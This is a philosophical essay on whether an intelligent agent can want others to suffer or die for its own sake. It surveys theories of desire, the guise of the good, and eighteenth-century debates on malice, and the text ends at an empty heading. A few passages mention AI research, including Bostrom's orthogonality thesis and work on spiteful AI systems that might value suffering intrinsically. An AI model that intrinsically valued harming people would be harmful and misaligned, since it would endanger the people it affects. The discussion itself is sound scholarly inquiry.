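# Can an intelligent agent fundamentally want others to suffer?

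## What it is to want others to suffer for its own sake

People usually hurt one another for some further purpose, such as money, safety or status. Philosophers have long asked whether an agent could also want others to suffer or die for its own sake. Some hold that no intelligent agent could, because the supposed desire makes no sense, rests on an error of reasoning, ruins whoever acts on it, or fades once its owner thinks it through. Others answer that intelligence does not limit what an agent fundamentally wants, so a brilliant and consistent tormentor is possible. The question is debated in moral philosophy, psychology and the theory of preferences, and more recently in writing on artificial intelligence. Much of the disagreement depends on which desire, and which kind of possibility, each side has in mind.

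### One beating, four motives

A prison guard might beat the same prisoner every evening because an enemy of the prisoner pays him for each beating, because he wants the whole wing to fear him, or because he believes that the prisoner murdered a child and deserves to suffer for it. Or he might want the prisoner to be in pain and have no further reason for wanting it.

The guards all beat the prisoner in the same way, but they would act differently if circumstances changed. The paid guard would stay at home if he were offered the same money to do so. The guard who wanted the wing to be afraid could stop the beatings if his new dog frightened the prisoners enough. The guard who believes the prisoner deserves to suffer for killing the child would stop, if he was sincere, once it was proved that somebody else did it. Nothing of this kind would satisfy or deter the guard who simply wants the prisoner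 to be in pain.

A desire is intrinsic when a person wants something for its own sake, and instrumental when he wants it as a means to something else. (Writers on AI call the object of an intrinsic desire a final goal.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that a desire can be both. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Similarly, a guard who is paid to hurt prisoners may also want their pain for its own sake, so finding a payoff does not rule out an intrinsic desire. The entry also describes realizer desires, where the thing a person wants is an instance of his end rather than a step towards it. For a guard who wants to dominate, beating a man who cannot hit back is a form of domination. But his desire to beat the man still depends on his wish to dominate, and some painless humiliation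 might satisfy that wish equally well.

In this report, a malevolent desire is an intrinsic desire that others suffer or die, whether or not satisfying it brings any pleasure. The guard who just wants the pain has an unconditional malevolent desire. The paid guard and the domineering guard don't have a malevolent desire unless they have one in addition to their other motives.

The guard who believes in desert is a harder case. He may want the murderer to suffer even if nobody hears of it and it deters no one, which makes the desire intrinsic, but it is also conditional. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) summarizes the view of the philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, who treat a desire as relating a person to two propositions, the object of the desire and the condition on which it applies. In the guard's case, the object is that the prisoner suffers and the condition is that he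 is guilty. When the condition is false, the desire lapses and is neither satisfied nor frustrated, like a child's wish that Santa Claus have a nice Christmas.

*Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post on Peter Railton's theory of desire, distinguishes conditional desires from two similar kinds, and a desire for someone to suffer can take either form. In the first, a person wants two things together, such as a prisoner being both guilty and in pain. A guard with this desire would be disappointed to learn that the prisoner is innocent. In the second, a belief causes a desire but isn't part of what the person wants. The post's example is someone who gets brain-freeze from ice cream so often that he comes to dislike ice cream itself, and still dislikes it after he learns how to avoid the brain-freeze. A guard who believes a prisoner is guilty could come to hate him in much the same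 way. Proof of innocence might or might not weaken the hatred, but the guard wants this man to suffer, and the man's suffering fully satisfies that desire even if he is innocent.

"Because he deserves it" can therefore describe an unconditional malevolent desire that grew out of a moral judgment. How the guard reacts to the news of innocence is probably the best evidence of which desire he has. Remorse suggests that the desire depended on guilt, while irritation suggests that it didn't. On the ordinary reading, the desire is conditional, and people who deny that anyone could want suffering as such can accept it without much trouble. They can say that the guard cares about justice and thinks that justice here consists in suffering, but they can't explain the unconditional desire that way.

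### Agents, desires and intelligence

An agent is anything that has desires and acts on its beliefs about how to fulfil them. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. According to the action-based theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Other theories explain desire in terms of pleasure, or of seeing something as good.

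What malevolence requires depends on which theory of desire is correct. If desiring something is being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be happening, then no one can have a malevolent desire without being disposed to enjoy the suffering or death of others. If desiring something is a matter of its appearing good, then no one can have a malevolent desire unless suffering or death appears good to them. The action-based theory has neither requirement, so malevolence seems easiest to have on that theory.

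Intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He distinguishes this from rationality, which many philosophers think requires more. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man might still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a tormentor could be at fault for what he wants and still be very good at getting it.

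### Sadism, spite and other neighbours

Sadism, in its usual sense in psychology, is taking pleasure in the suffering of others. A sadist may lack a malevolent desire, because he may want the suffering only as a means to a thrill that a pill could equally give him. Someone with a malevolent desire may also take no pleasure in the suffering, and work grimly for years to make an enemy miserable. Some writers on the risk of very large-scale suffering use "sadism" more widely, for any intrinsic preference that there be more suffering, at least in some contexts. This sense doesn't require pleasure, and it includes the wish that wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. It is close to malevolent desire as defined above, but leaves out the desire for death.

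Schadenfreude is pleasure at learning of someone's misfortune, and a person can feel it without having wished for the misfortune. A man who laughs when a pompous colleague falls into a pond may never have wanted that to happen or been willing to push him.

Indifference may do more damage than wanting others to suffer, but it involves no interest in suffering at all. Suppose a factory owner poisons a river because the clean process costs more. If the two processes cost the same, he would not care which he used. A malevolent owner would choose the poisonous one even if it cost somewhat more.

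Biologists and economists often use "spite" to mean this willingness to accept a loss in order to make another worse off. "Costly harm" is a safer name, because the behaviour alone doesn't show the motive. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) instead defines spite by its motive, as harm done for its own sake with any benefits secondary, whereas harm in punishment is a means to an end. The paper illustrates the difference with two earlier experiments on primates. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them, whereas capuchins removed it whenever the partner had more, regardless of how the partner had got it. The paper interprets the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. But the capuchins may have hated having less than their partner, and cared about the partner's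 loss only as a way to close the gap.

A third use comes from research on conflict between AI systems. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. The paper lists three kinds of spite: spite towards others in general, vengefulness towards those who have wronged the agent or broken a norm, and spite towards a particular group. It excludes punishment meant only to deter.

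Spite, defined more narrowly as an intrinsic desire that other agents' preferences be frustrated, whatever those agents feel, is distinct from the desire that they suffer. Someone who secretly burns a dead novelist's last manuscript, knowing that she wanted it published, frustrates her preference without causing her pain. Someone who torments a penitent seeking pain can satisfy a malevolent desire that he suffer, but not a spiteful one, because the penitent gets what he wants. Macé and colleagues do not firmly separate the two desires. They define spite in terms of preferences but describe its three kinds partly in terms of harming agents, and one of the outcomes they fear is an AI system that creates suffering because it values suffering intrinsically. In practice the two overlap a lot, since people mostly dislike having their plans wrecked.

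In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines anger as a painful impulse to conspicuous revenge for an unjustified slight, always directed at a particular person. The avenger wants more than the offender's pain. In Aristotle's example, Odysseus would not have thought himself avenged on the Cyclops unless the Cyclops knew who had blinded him and why. Aristotle also says that anger subsides when the offender admits the fault and is sorry, or has already suffered worse than the angry person would have inflicted. Someone who unconditionally wanted the offender to suffer would have no reason to stop wanting it in either case.

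### Wanting suffering and wanting death

The same work draws an early distinction between wanting someone to suffer and wanting them dead. According to Aristotle, an angry man wants his victims to feel, while a hater wants them to cease to exist and does not mind whether they feel anything. Anger therefore ends when its object dies, because the dead cannot feel what the angry man wanted them to feel. Aristotle quotes Homer's Apollo, who says that Achilles, still abusing Hector's corpse, is venting his fury on senseless clay.

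Wanting others to suffer can conflict with wanting them dead. If a captive would otherwise suffer for twenty more years, killing him today prevents all of that suffering. An agent that wanted as much suffering as possible would therefore have reason to feed its victims and treat their illnesses, while one that wanted them dead would have reason to kill them quickly. Killing can also add suffering, since dying may hurt and survivors grieve. An agent that wants suffering in general might therefore kill some people to torment others, but it would give up any suffering the dead would otherwise have gone on to feel.

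A desire for a particular person's death also differs from a desire for their suffering because it can be fully satisfied. Dying can take a long time, but death happens only once to each victim and can't be prolonged. Suffering varies in intensity and duration, and a tormentor can prolong it or start it again, so a desire for as much of it as possible has no natural end.

Both desires differ from wanting someone's death for that person's sake. A daughter who hopes her mother's last illness will be short wants the death as a means of ending her mother's pain, and her wish is kind.

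### Four questions in "is it possible?"

Wanting others to suffer for its own sake may not be a coherent desire. If wanting something requires seeing some good in it, and nobody can see good in another's suffering as such, then the description of a purely malevolent agent contradicts itself. Whatever state an agent was in, it would not be a desire for others to suffer for its own sake.

Whether any creature has had such a desire is a separate, empirical question. Macé and colleagues judge that a general, unconditional preference for imposing great harm on others is rare in humans, while the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. The desire might die out wherever it arose because creatures that had it reliably injured themselves or provoked others into destroying them.

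A further question is whether a fully rational agent could want others to suffer for its own sake. The standard test case is Allan Gibbard's "coherent Caligula", an imagined agent who aims to maximize the suffering of others and makes no mistake about logic, the facts or the means to his end. Anyone who calls him irrational has to find some other fault. His desire would undermine itself if it conflicted with his own commitments, for instance if acting for any reason at all committed an agent to a norm that the desire breaks.

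The last question is whether the desire would survive reflection and success. In Richard Brandt's 1979 test, which Murphy (1999) quotes, a person repeatedly and clearly confronts a desire with the relevant facts to see whether it remains. A desire that fades under this test undermines itself, because it depends on ignorance or inattention. Success can also undermine a desire. Bostrom mentions an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that wants everyone else dead runs out of people if it gets its way. Brandt calls a desire irrational exactly when it fails his test, so on his view, whether a desire is rational and whether it survives reflection are the same question. Philosophers who believe in reasons that do not depend on anyone's desires will want to treat these as separate questions, because a person might reflect for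 a lifetime and never notice such a reason.

With these senses separated, the two opposed claims can take an exact form:

- **Impossibility:** no intelligent agent can have an unconditional intrinsic desire that others suffer or die.
- **Independence:** no level of intelligence, however high, rules out such a desire.

These views contradict each other only if both use "intelligent" and "can" in the same sense. Those who defend impossibility usually take intelligence to include a full grasp of what suffering is and a sensitivity to reasons, while defenders of independence mean skill at reaching goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, uses the second sense, and Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of it in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Bostrom says his thesis could hold even if objective moral facts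 moved everyone who fully understood them, since an agent might plan perfectly and lack that understanding.

If there are such facts, a tormentor who plans brilliantly but has never grasped them is intelligible and could exist. He could not be fully rational, and whether his desire would survive reflection depends on whether reflection would ever lead him to grasp those facts. If there are no such facts, an agent that reasons without fault and wishes only that everyone else be dead can be fully rational, and it would have nothing more to do once that happened.

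The questions are related. Finding one creature with the desire would show that the desire is intelligible. If the desire is unintelligible, no creature has it, rational or otherwise, and every apparent case must really be a desire for dominance, for people to get what they deserve, or for thrills. An argument against intelligibility would therefore settle the most. The best-known one starts from the claim that whoever wants something must see some good in it.

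## Whether anyone can desire what they see as bad

The guise of the good is the claim that an agent sees whatever it desires or intentionally does as good in some respect. One argument that an intelligent agent cannot fundamentally want others to suffer starts from this claim.

1. Whoever desires something sees it as good.
2. Suffering is bad.
3. Whoever sees suffering as it is sees it as bad, and therefore doesn't see it as good.
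4. So no one who sees suffering as it is desires it.

The same argument applies to death, if death is bad. The conclusion covers only intrinsic desires, and it allows for tormentors who fail to see suffering as it is. Showing that no intelligent agent could want suffering would require the further premise that every intelligent agent sees suffering as it is.

The first premise has stronger and weaker versions. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, describes a broad version that covers every mental state that can move an agent, and a more radical one that adds the converse, that people desire whatever they think good. The argument doesn't need the converse. Gregory distinguishes the guise of the good from a similar view, the guise of reasons, on which people desire to act only in ways they believe they have reason to. The difference matters little here, because someone who sees nothing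 good in another's pain will usually see no reason to cause it either.

### Plato, Aquinas and Kant

Plato's *Meno* contains an early version of the argument. Meno defines virtue as desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates replies that everyone desires good things, so this desire can't make one person better than another. Meno objects that some people desire bad things. Some of them mistake the bad things for good ones, he says, and others want them knowing they are bad.

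Socrates argues that people who mistake bad things for good ones really desire the good, because they are after what they suppose to be good. Meno then agrees that desiring something means desiring to possess it. Someone who desires a bad thing must either think that it benefits whoever gets it or know that it harms him. If he thinks it a benefit, he doesn't know that it is bad, and he is mistaken like the others. If he knows that it harms whoever gets it, he knows that it will harm him, because he wants to get it himself. But harm makes people miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. Socrates concludes that nobody desires bad things while knowing that they are bad.

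The argument depends on Meno's agreement that to desire something is to desire to possess it. But a man who wants his neighbour's barn to burn down doesn't want to possess the fire. A tormentor wants somebody else to suffer, and he can know exactly how much this harms his victim without expecting any harm to himself. Plato could reply that people who hurt others damage themselves, as Socrates argues in other dialogues, but that claim about the consequences of cruelty needs its own defence. Even when people want something for themselves, the argument assumes that nobody wants to be miserable, and people who hate themselves sometimes seem to want to be.

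Scholars also disagree about what Socrates means when he says that everyone desires the good. *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6* (Wolfsdorf, 2006) describes a subjectivist interpretation, on which people desire things they believe are good. On the objectivist interpretation, people desire what is in fact good, even when they mistakenly pursue something else. A tormentor who mistakenly thinks the suffering of others is good would therefore desire it on the subjectivist interpretation but not on the objectivist one. The objectivist interpretation would thus preserve the claim that nobody desires evil.

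Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave a version of the first premise that didn't depend on self-interest. In the *Summa Theologiae* he holds that to be good is to be the sort of thing that attracts desire, so nothing can attract desire by being evil. People pursue evil things only for some good that comes with them. A fornicator is after pleasure, just as a lion that kills a stag is after food. The good doesn't have to be real, as long as the person believes the thing is good.

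Augustine's account of a theft in the *Confessions* is the classic test of this view. As a boy, he and some friends stole pears from a neighbour's tree, although he had better pears at home, and threw most of them to pigs. He writes that he loved the wrongdoing itself. Schmid reports in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft* that scholars since Aquinas have mostly read Augustine as going on to explain away this apparent love of wrongdoing by finding some good that the boy was after. Schmid notes that Augustine gives two such explanations, which seem incompatible. Augustine writes that the theft gave him a counterfeit of God's freedom, and also that he would never have done it without the company. His trouble settling on one explanation suggests that people can easily find a good to explain an act after the event.

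Augustine's theft of the pears is a poor test of malevolence, because he says he wanted to do wrong but doesn't say he wanted the tree's owner to suffer.

Immanuel Kant accepted something like the guise of the good, but his denial that humans can have a "devilish" will rests on other grounds. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) he argues that every human being recognizes the moral law and has some motive to obey it. An evil person ranks the law below self-love and does his duty only when it doesn't require too great a sacrifice. A devilish being would go further and do wrong because it is wrong, which Kant thought no human could do.

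Kant's denial that people can do evil because it is evil rules out almost no malevolent desires. A man who loves to watch others suffer, and puts this love above his duty, has an evil will of the ordinary human kind. He needn't care whether the moral law forbids his cruelty, and might be pleased if it didn't. Kant lists joy in other people's misfortunes, along with envy and ingratitude, among what he calls diabolical vices. He gives a psychological explanation of these vices, tracing them to rivalry and the fear that others will gain the upper hand, but he doesn't prove that joy in others' misfortunes could have no other source.

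### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) has had the most influence on the modern debate. Anscombe asks the reader to imagine a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what he wants it for, he says he doesn't want it for anything. He may still see something in it, perhaps because it is a symbol of something or because he finds it delightful to look at. But if he says he sees nothing in it and just happens to want it, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense.

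The man has failed to give what Anscombe calls a desirability characterization, a description of the thing he wants that shows what is desirable about it. According to Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations*, she claims that there is no point in repeating the question "Why do you want that?" once somebody has given such a description. If a woman says she is going to the lake because swimming there is pleasant, it would be silly to ask why she wants something pleasant.

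*On Desiring the Desirable*, an article by E. J. Bond, distinguishes two requirements in Anscombe's text. The person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and the feature he sees as good must really be one of the many forms of good, though he may be wrong about whether the thing has it. A man who mistakes vinegar for wine can intelligibly want it for its taste. If he wants the bottle because it contains an odd number of molecules, and thinks this is good in itself, he hasn't yet made himself understood.

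Anscombe's requirements are less strict than they sound, as her own examples show. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan says "Evil be thou my good", and Anscombe doesn't think this has to be senseless. If someone asks Satan what is good about evil, he can answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that choosing evil keeps his will free and unsubmissive. Freedom is a form of good, so his answer meets her requirements.

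In another example from the same book, some Nazis are trapped and certain to die, and one of them sets up a mortar to kill a group of Jewish children nearby. Asked why, he says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour this way. Anscombe accepts his answer as a desirability characterization, because we can understand from it what he sees in the killing, even while thinking it monstrous. So Anscombe, who wrote the best-known modern defence of the thesis, didn't think it ruled out murderous aims, even ones that could no longer benefit the murderer.

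### The case against the first premise

Critics have mostly tried to show that people can desire things they see no good in. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, gives the everyday case of a woman who makes a cutting remark because it will hurt, and who admits that this reason makes her action thoroughly bad.

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker argued that what people value and what attracts them can differ, because moods, energy and interest also affect what people want. A man in despair can see much good he could do and have no wish to do it. A man in a rage can want to destroy something without thinking that its destruction would be good. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, cites Stocker's article as showing that real malevolent desires exist. She describes them as desires whose satisfaction grows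 with the other person's loss. For example, someone who wants another person to fail in their ambitions is more satisfied the more that person fails.

Michael Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, thinks such cases settle the matter. He argues that especially perverse people can be moved to do something by the very considerations that seem to them to count against doing it. This is his reply to philosophers who hold that whatever moves us must at least seem to justify our action.

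Defenders of the guise of the good can answer each example by redescribing it. Perhaps the woman who made the cutting remark enjoyed the feeling of power, or thought for a moment that her victim deserved it. Sometimes this will be true, but if a defender insists that something like this must have been present, even if the woman sincerely denies it, the example is no longer a test of the thesis. Neither side can win by examples alone, so it matters why anyone should expect desire to involve seeing something good in what is desired.

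David Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, thinks that philosophers have tried to merge two accounts of action. In one, a desire and a belief cause the action: someone wants to know the time, believes that looking at his watch will tell him, and looks. In the other, a person acts because he grasps something that justifies the action. The accounts don't match, because the proposition "I know the time" doesn't by itself justify looking at a watch. Someone who dreaded knowing the time would look away from his watch because of the same belief.

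One way to make the two stories match is to put a value judgment into the desire. Velleman's example is Donald Davidson's account of a cook who adds sage to a stew. Davidson expresses the cook's desire as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", which implies that adding sage is desirable too. Velleman objects that small children want things long before they have any concept of the desirable. A defender might reply that the judgment only expresses the desire and isn't part of it. But then a person could act on the desire without grasping any justification, and the two stories would again fail to match.

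Velleman then considers a more careful version, in which the goodness belongs to the attitude of desiring instead of to what the person thinks. He grants that to believe something is to regard it as true, and that to desire something is to regard it as to be made true, but denies that regarding something as to be made true is a judgment of its value. He compares belief with assuming something for the sake of argument. Someone who assumes a thing also regards it as true, but unlike a believer, he isn't trying to get the truth right. In Velleman's view, desire isn't an attempt to get the good right, so a person can want something without judging, even mistakenly, that it is worth having.

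Velleman objects that Anscombe's Satan is too respectable, because he rejects goodness only for something he thinks is better, and so remains a sincere lover of the good who has made a large mistake. *Is Satan a lover of the good?* (2000) makes a similar complaint and proposes that Satan loves only success in action. Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?*, takes Anscombe's side, drawing on Kierkegaard's description of a kind of despair in which a person clings defiantly to his own torment. Kierkegaard compares him to a slip of the pen that refuses correction so it can stand as evidence against its author. Even this person seems to think he has a point to make, but he shows only that some defiant agents see a good in their defiance, and Velleman needs just one who doesn't. Holmen (2015), in *Action and the problem of evil*, argues that nothing in the nature of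 human agency rules such a person out.

Kieran Setiya gives a different argument against the premise in *Sympathy for the Devil* (2010). Someone who acts for a reason can say why he is acting. According to Setiya, this answer has to explain the action but doesn't have to justify it, even in the agent's own eyes. For example, "Because it will hurt him" is a good answer to the question of why someone made a remark. Setiya also doubts that seeing an action as good is enough to make it intelligible. If a man taps every lamp post he passes and says only that tapping them is good, his behavior is as puzzling as before.

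David Sussman makes a more limited criticism in *For Badness' Sake* (2009). According to a 2010 blog summary, he observes that pure malice and spite are much less baffling than they would be if all intentional action aimed at a good. We don't treat spiteful people as insane. He suggests that behaviour is intentional because of a guiding concern, which determines what the person counts as a help or a danger and lets him adjust as circumstances change. Even a revolting project such as eating excrement can have such a concern, since a person can do it well or badly and take care over it.

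But Sussman thinks that perversity can't become a general policy. A person's concerns have to guide him in dealing with other people, who ask him to justify what he does and whose help he may need. Someone who pursues the bad because it is bad has no justification to give them, and in time he will lose track of what he is aiming at. If he does settle into a stable pattern of action, he has turned the bad into his own version of the good. On this view, the guise of the good would hold for a person's actions in general, though single acts could be exceptions.

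This is a real difficulty for someone who aims at badness in general, because he needs some idea of what is bad before he knows what to do. It is less of a difficulty for someone who wants other people to suffer, because he can tell from his victims' screams whether he is succeeding. He may have trouble justifying himself to his neighbours, but he can lie to them, and a group of people who share his desire wouldn't ask him to justify it.

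### The best defence

Recent defenders have given up the idea that every desire contains the thought "this would be good". In *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad* (2018), Tenenbaum calls this the content version of the thesis and argues that it can't adequately account for perverse motives. He prefers an attitude version. A review of his earlier book, *Appearances of the Good*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that to desire a thing is for it to appear good to the agent from some evaluative perspective.

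An appearance can persist when a person knows better, as when a straight stick half in water looks bent. The woman who made the cutting remark can likewise judge that hurting her victim was bad in every way, although for a moment it appeared good to her. Tenenbaum compares perverse action with a similar failing in belief. Suppose a contrarian is drawn to believe things because the evidence is against them. However odd his reasons, believing something still means taking it to be true. By the same reasoning, someone who does a thing because it is bad still desires it, and so it appears good to him. Treating desire as an appearance also answers the objection about small children, since a toy can attract them even though they have no concept of the desirable.

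Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, answers Setiya's worry about intelligibility. He agrees that merely appearing good to the agent doesn't make an action intelligible. The action has to appear to have some more substantive evaluative property. For example, the man's tapping of lamp posts would begin to make sense if it struck him as playful or reverent.

These replies deal with most of the counter-examples, though perhaps not with Velleman's deeper point. Belief has its own standard, truth, and a false belief fails to meet it. Tenenbaum needs desire to have its own standard too, so that a desire for something worthless is defective as well as unfortunate for the person who has it. Velleman denies that desire has such a standard. It is hard to see what example could settle the disagreement, since both can describe the same spiteful person in their own terms. But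 even if Tenenbaum is right, the argument does not rule out malevolence.

### Wanting pain and wanting badness

A person can want something that is bad without wanting it because it is bad. Smokers want cigarettes, which harm them, for the taste or the calm. The guise of the good requires only that the thing appear good in some respect, however bad it is in other respects and however well the person knows that.

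So the third premise doesn't follow from the second. Imagine a man who finds the sound of a prisoner crying delightful. He knows that the crying means pain and that the pain is terrible for the prisoner, and he would lose interest if it weren't. He can consistently see the pain as bad for the prisoner and delightful in itself. Another tormentor might find the pain fitting, because he despises the prisoner and thinks that people like him belong in misery. A third might be fascinated by the way a strong man gradually breaks down. All three want the prisoner to suffer, and all three can give a desirability characterization of what they want.

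Defenders of the guise of the good had already noticed that harm can be part of what a person wants. In Anscombe's discussion of revenge, a man who kills his brother's killer has to think of what he is doing as harm, or it wouldn't be revenge. Aquinas goes further, writing that an angry man wants evil for his enemy as something just, while a man who hates wants it as evil. If Aquinas is consistent, he must mean evil for the enemy. The hater can see his enemy's ruin as good because it is bad for his enemy.

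A man who delights in a prisoner's crying may want the pain for its own sake, and not just as a means to his delight. A sadist who would settle for a pill that gave him the same thrill wants the pain only as a means. But a gardener who finds her roses beautiful wants the roses themselves to flourish, and wouldn't be content with a drug that made her feel as if they had. Their beauty is what she sees in them, not a separate thing she uses them to get. A tormentor can be related to pain in the same way. He might turn down the pill, and might want the prisoner's suffering to continue after he himself had died and could no longer enjoy it. Whether any actual person has been like this is a question for the evidence on cruelty.

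If a tormentor sees a prisoner's pain as fitting only because he believes the prisoner is guilty, his desire for it is conditional on that belief. But if he finds the pain delightful or fascinating, his desire doesn't depend on the prisoner's guilt. The guise of the good, the view that we desire only what we see as good in some way, is therefore compatible with an unconditional malevolent desire.

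A defender of the argument could strengthen the third premise to say that a person who fully understood suffering couldn't see anything good in it in any respect. The conclusion would then follow, but it would depend mainly on what suffering is like and whether pain is objectively bad, and less on the guise of the good. The tormentor's fault would be that he doesn't fully understand suffering.

### What the thesis would rule out

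If the guise of the good is true, nobody can want others to suffer unless their suffering appears good to him in some respect. That rules out a devil who is drawn to suffering only because it is bad, and to whom even rebellion and mischief don't appear good. Anscombe's version also rules out a guard who wants a prisoner in pain but can't say what he sees in it, like the man in her example who wants a saucer of mud. If the guard adds that he likes to hear the prisoner beg, his desire becomes intelligible.

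Tenenbaum's version excludes even less. If desiring something just is its appearing good, then the prisoner's pain appears good to any guard who desires it, even if he can't explain why it attracts him. Boswell would count the beating as intelligible to the guard himself only if the pain seemed something more definite to him, such as funny or fitting, but cruel people have usually had such descriptions available.

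## Whether human cruelty is ever wanted for its own sake

The guise of the good allows for a tormentor who finds another person's pain delightful or fitting. Whether any real person has been like that is a factual question, which eighteenth-century British moralists debated under the name "disinterested malice". "Disinterested" then meant "not self-interested", according to a glossary at Early Modern Texts. Someone has disinterested malice towards another person if he wants that person to suffer and gains nothing by it except, presumably, satisfaction.

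### The dispute over disinterested malice

Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), says there is no "ill-will in one man towards another, emulation and resentment being away". Emulation is the desire to equal or surpass others. Butler says envy has the same aim but pursues it by bringing others down, so the envious man does harm only as a means. He adds that even the most wicked people would rather get what they want by innocent means, if those were as easy and effective.

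Butler's denial is weaker than it first appears. He sets aside resentment, which causes a great deal of cruelty. He also admits that some people have almost no natural affection for others, but replies that we should judge human nature by what most people are like, so a handful of real sadists wouldn't refute him.

Francis Hutcheson makes a similar denial in his *Inquiry* of 1725 (online edition, Faded Page, 2010), though his wording varies. In one place he writes that human nature seems "scarce capable" of a calm, ultimate desire for the misery of people who are no threat to us. Later he says that calm malice is "rarely found", and a few pages after that, that vicious actions never come from "ultimate deliberate Malice".

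Hutcheson's main argument is a thought experiment about pirates. Everyone is glad when pirates are destroyed, he says. But suppose some of them were stranded forever on a desert island, where they could never trouble anybody again, and we remembered that they could still become friends, husbands and parents. Hutcheson thinks everyone would then want them to reform and found an honest society rather than kill one another or die under torture.

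Most readers probably would, but the example can't show that everyone would. It also concerns what people want after they have calmed down and thought about the pirates' good prospects, so it is better evidence about which desires survive reflection than about which desires people have. Hutcheson himself grants that we might feel calm malice towards someone we believed to be necessarily and unalterably evil, though he doubts that a good God has made any such being. People have often believed their enemies were evil in this way, so the exception could cover many real cases.

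David Hume writes in *Why Utility pleases*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), that "absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice has never, perhaps, place in any human breast". Philosophers who cite him as flatly denying that such malice exists leave out the "perhaps". Hume's evidence is that nobody would tread on the gouty toes of someone he had no quarrel with as willingly as on the pavement. He suggests that even Nero may have been cruel out of constant fear and resentment.

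Hume had said more about malice in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section "Of malice and envy", he accepts that people enjoy the misery of others who have done them no harm, and tries to explain this by arguing that we judge things by comparison. If a man warms one hand and cools the other, the same water will feel cold to the warm hand and hot to the cool one. We judge our own happiness in the same way, so another person's misery makes our own lot look better. The other person's pain is unpleasant to us in itself, but the comparison is pleasant. Hume defines malice as an unprovoked desire to harm someone "in order to reap a pleasure from the comparison".

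On Hume's account, the malicious man wants another person's misery only as a means to feeling better about himself, not for its own sake. We compare ourselves with people near us, as a common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general, and a poet seldom envies a philosopher. A man whose malice worked this way would therefore take little interest in the pain of strangers whose lives had nothing to do with his.

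But the *Treatise* treats hatred differently. In *Of compassion*, Hume calls the desire for the misery of people we hate "an arbitrary and original instinct". In *Of the direct passions*, he puts the desire to punish our enemies in the same class as hunger and lust. He says these desires produce pleasure and pain when we satisfy or frustrate them, but don't arise from the prospect of either. So the philosopher best known for doubting disinterested malice doubted that anyone wants others to suffer without provocation, but thought that people who hate someone want him to suffer for no further end.

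In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), Arthur Schopenhauer held that people act from only three basic motives, which Philosophy Now's *Schopenhauer's Compassionate Morality* lists as egoism (the desire for one's own well-being), malice (the desire for another's woe) and compassion (the desire for another's well-being). In the translation at Project Gutenberg, he says that an egoist may commit any crime, but the pain he causes is only a means or an accident, whereas malice and cruelty make the misery of others "the end in itself". The egoist's rule is to injure everyone if it brings him an advantage, while the malicious man's rule is to injure everyone as much as he can. Schopenhauer thought that everyone has all three motives to some degree.

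This disagreement is partly about words. Schopenhauer counts envy, anger and the thirst for revenge as forms of spitefulness, while Butler and Hume exclude these motives and then deny that any malice remains. All three could agree that an angry man may want his enemy to suffer, but they would still disagree about whether a man could want this for someone he neither envied nor had any quarrel with.

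Schopenhauer gives little evidence that people ever want others to suffer for its own sake. He appeals to the open enjoyment some people take in seeing others suffer, which he calls diabolical. Yet when he discusses kind actions, he concedes that we can observe only the act, never the motive, so it is always possible that an apparently generous man acted for a selfish reason. By the same reasoning, an apparently malicious man may also have acted for a selfish reason.

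### What an experiment has to exclude

Hutcheson devised tests to show that kindness isn't selfish, and we can adapt them to test cruelty. In one, God offers either to relieve a friend's misery or to erase our memory of him. Someone who only wanted to end his own distress would be as happy with either. Likewise, a sadist who only wanted a thrill would be as happy with a false memory of his victim's pain as with the pain itself. In another test, God tells a good man that he is about to be annihilated but may first choose whether his children will be happy or miserable. If a cruel man in his place chose misery for a stranger, he couldn't be doing it for any pleasure still to come.

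Nobody can run these tests in a laboratory. A psychologist can only make harming someone possible and try to remove every other reason for doing it. There are at least six to remove:

- **Gain.** Harming the victim must earn the participant nothing, and preferably cost him something.
- **Status.** It must not put him ahead of the victim, or show the victim or anyone else that he has power. Hume's pleasure by comparison belongs here.
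- **Revenge.** The victim must have done nothing to him, and he must not expect the victim to do anything.
- **Fairness.** The victim must not have more than he does, or have got it undeservedly.
- **Curiosity.** He must already know what will happen, or have something harmless and equally novel to try.
- **Boredom.** He must have something else interesting to do.

An experiment that removed all six would still have to show that the participant wanted someone to suffer. A person might like the noise a machine makes, or like breaking things, and not care whether anyone is hurt.

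### Paying to destroy other people's money

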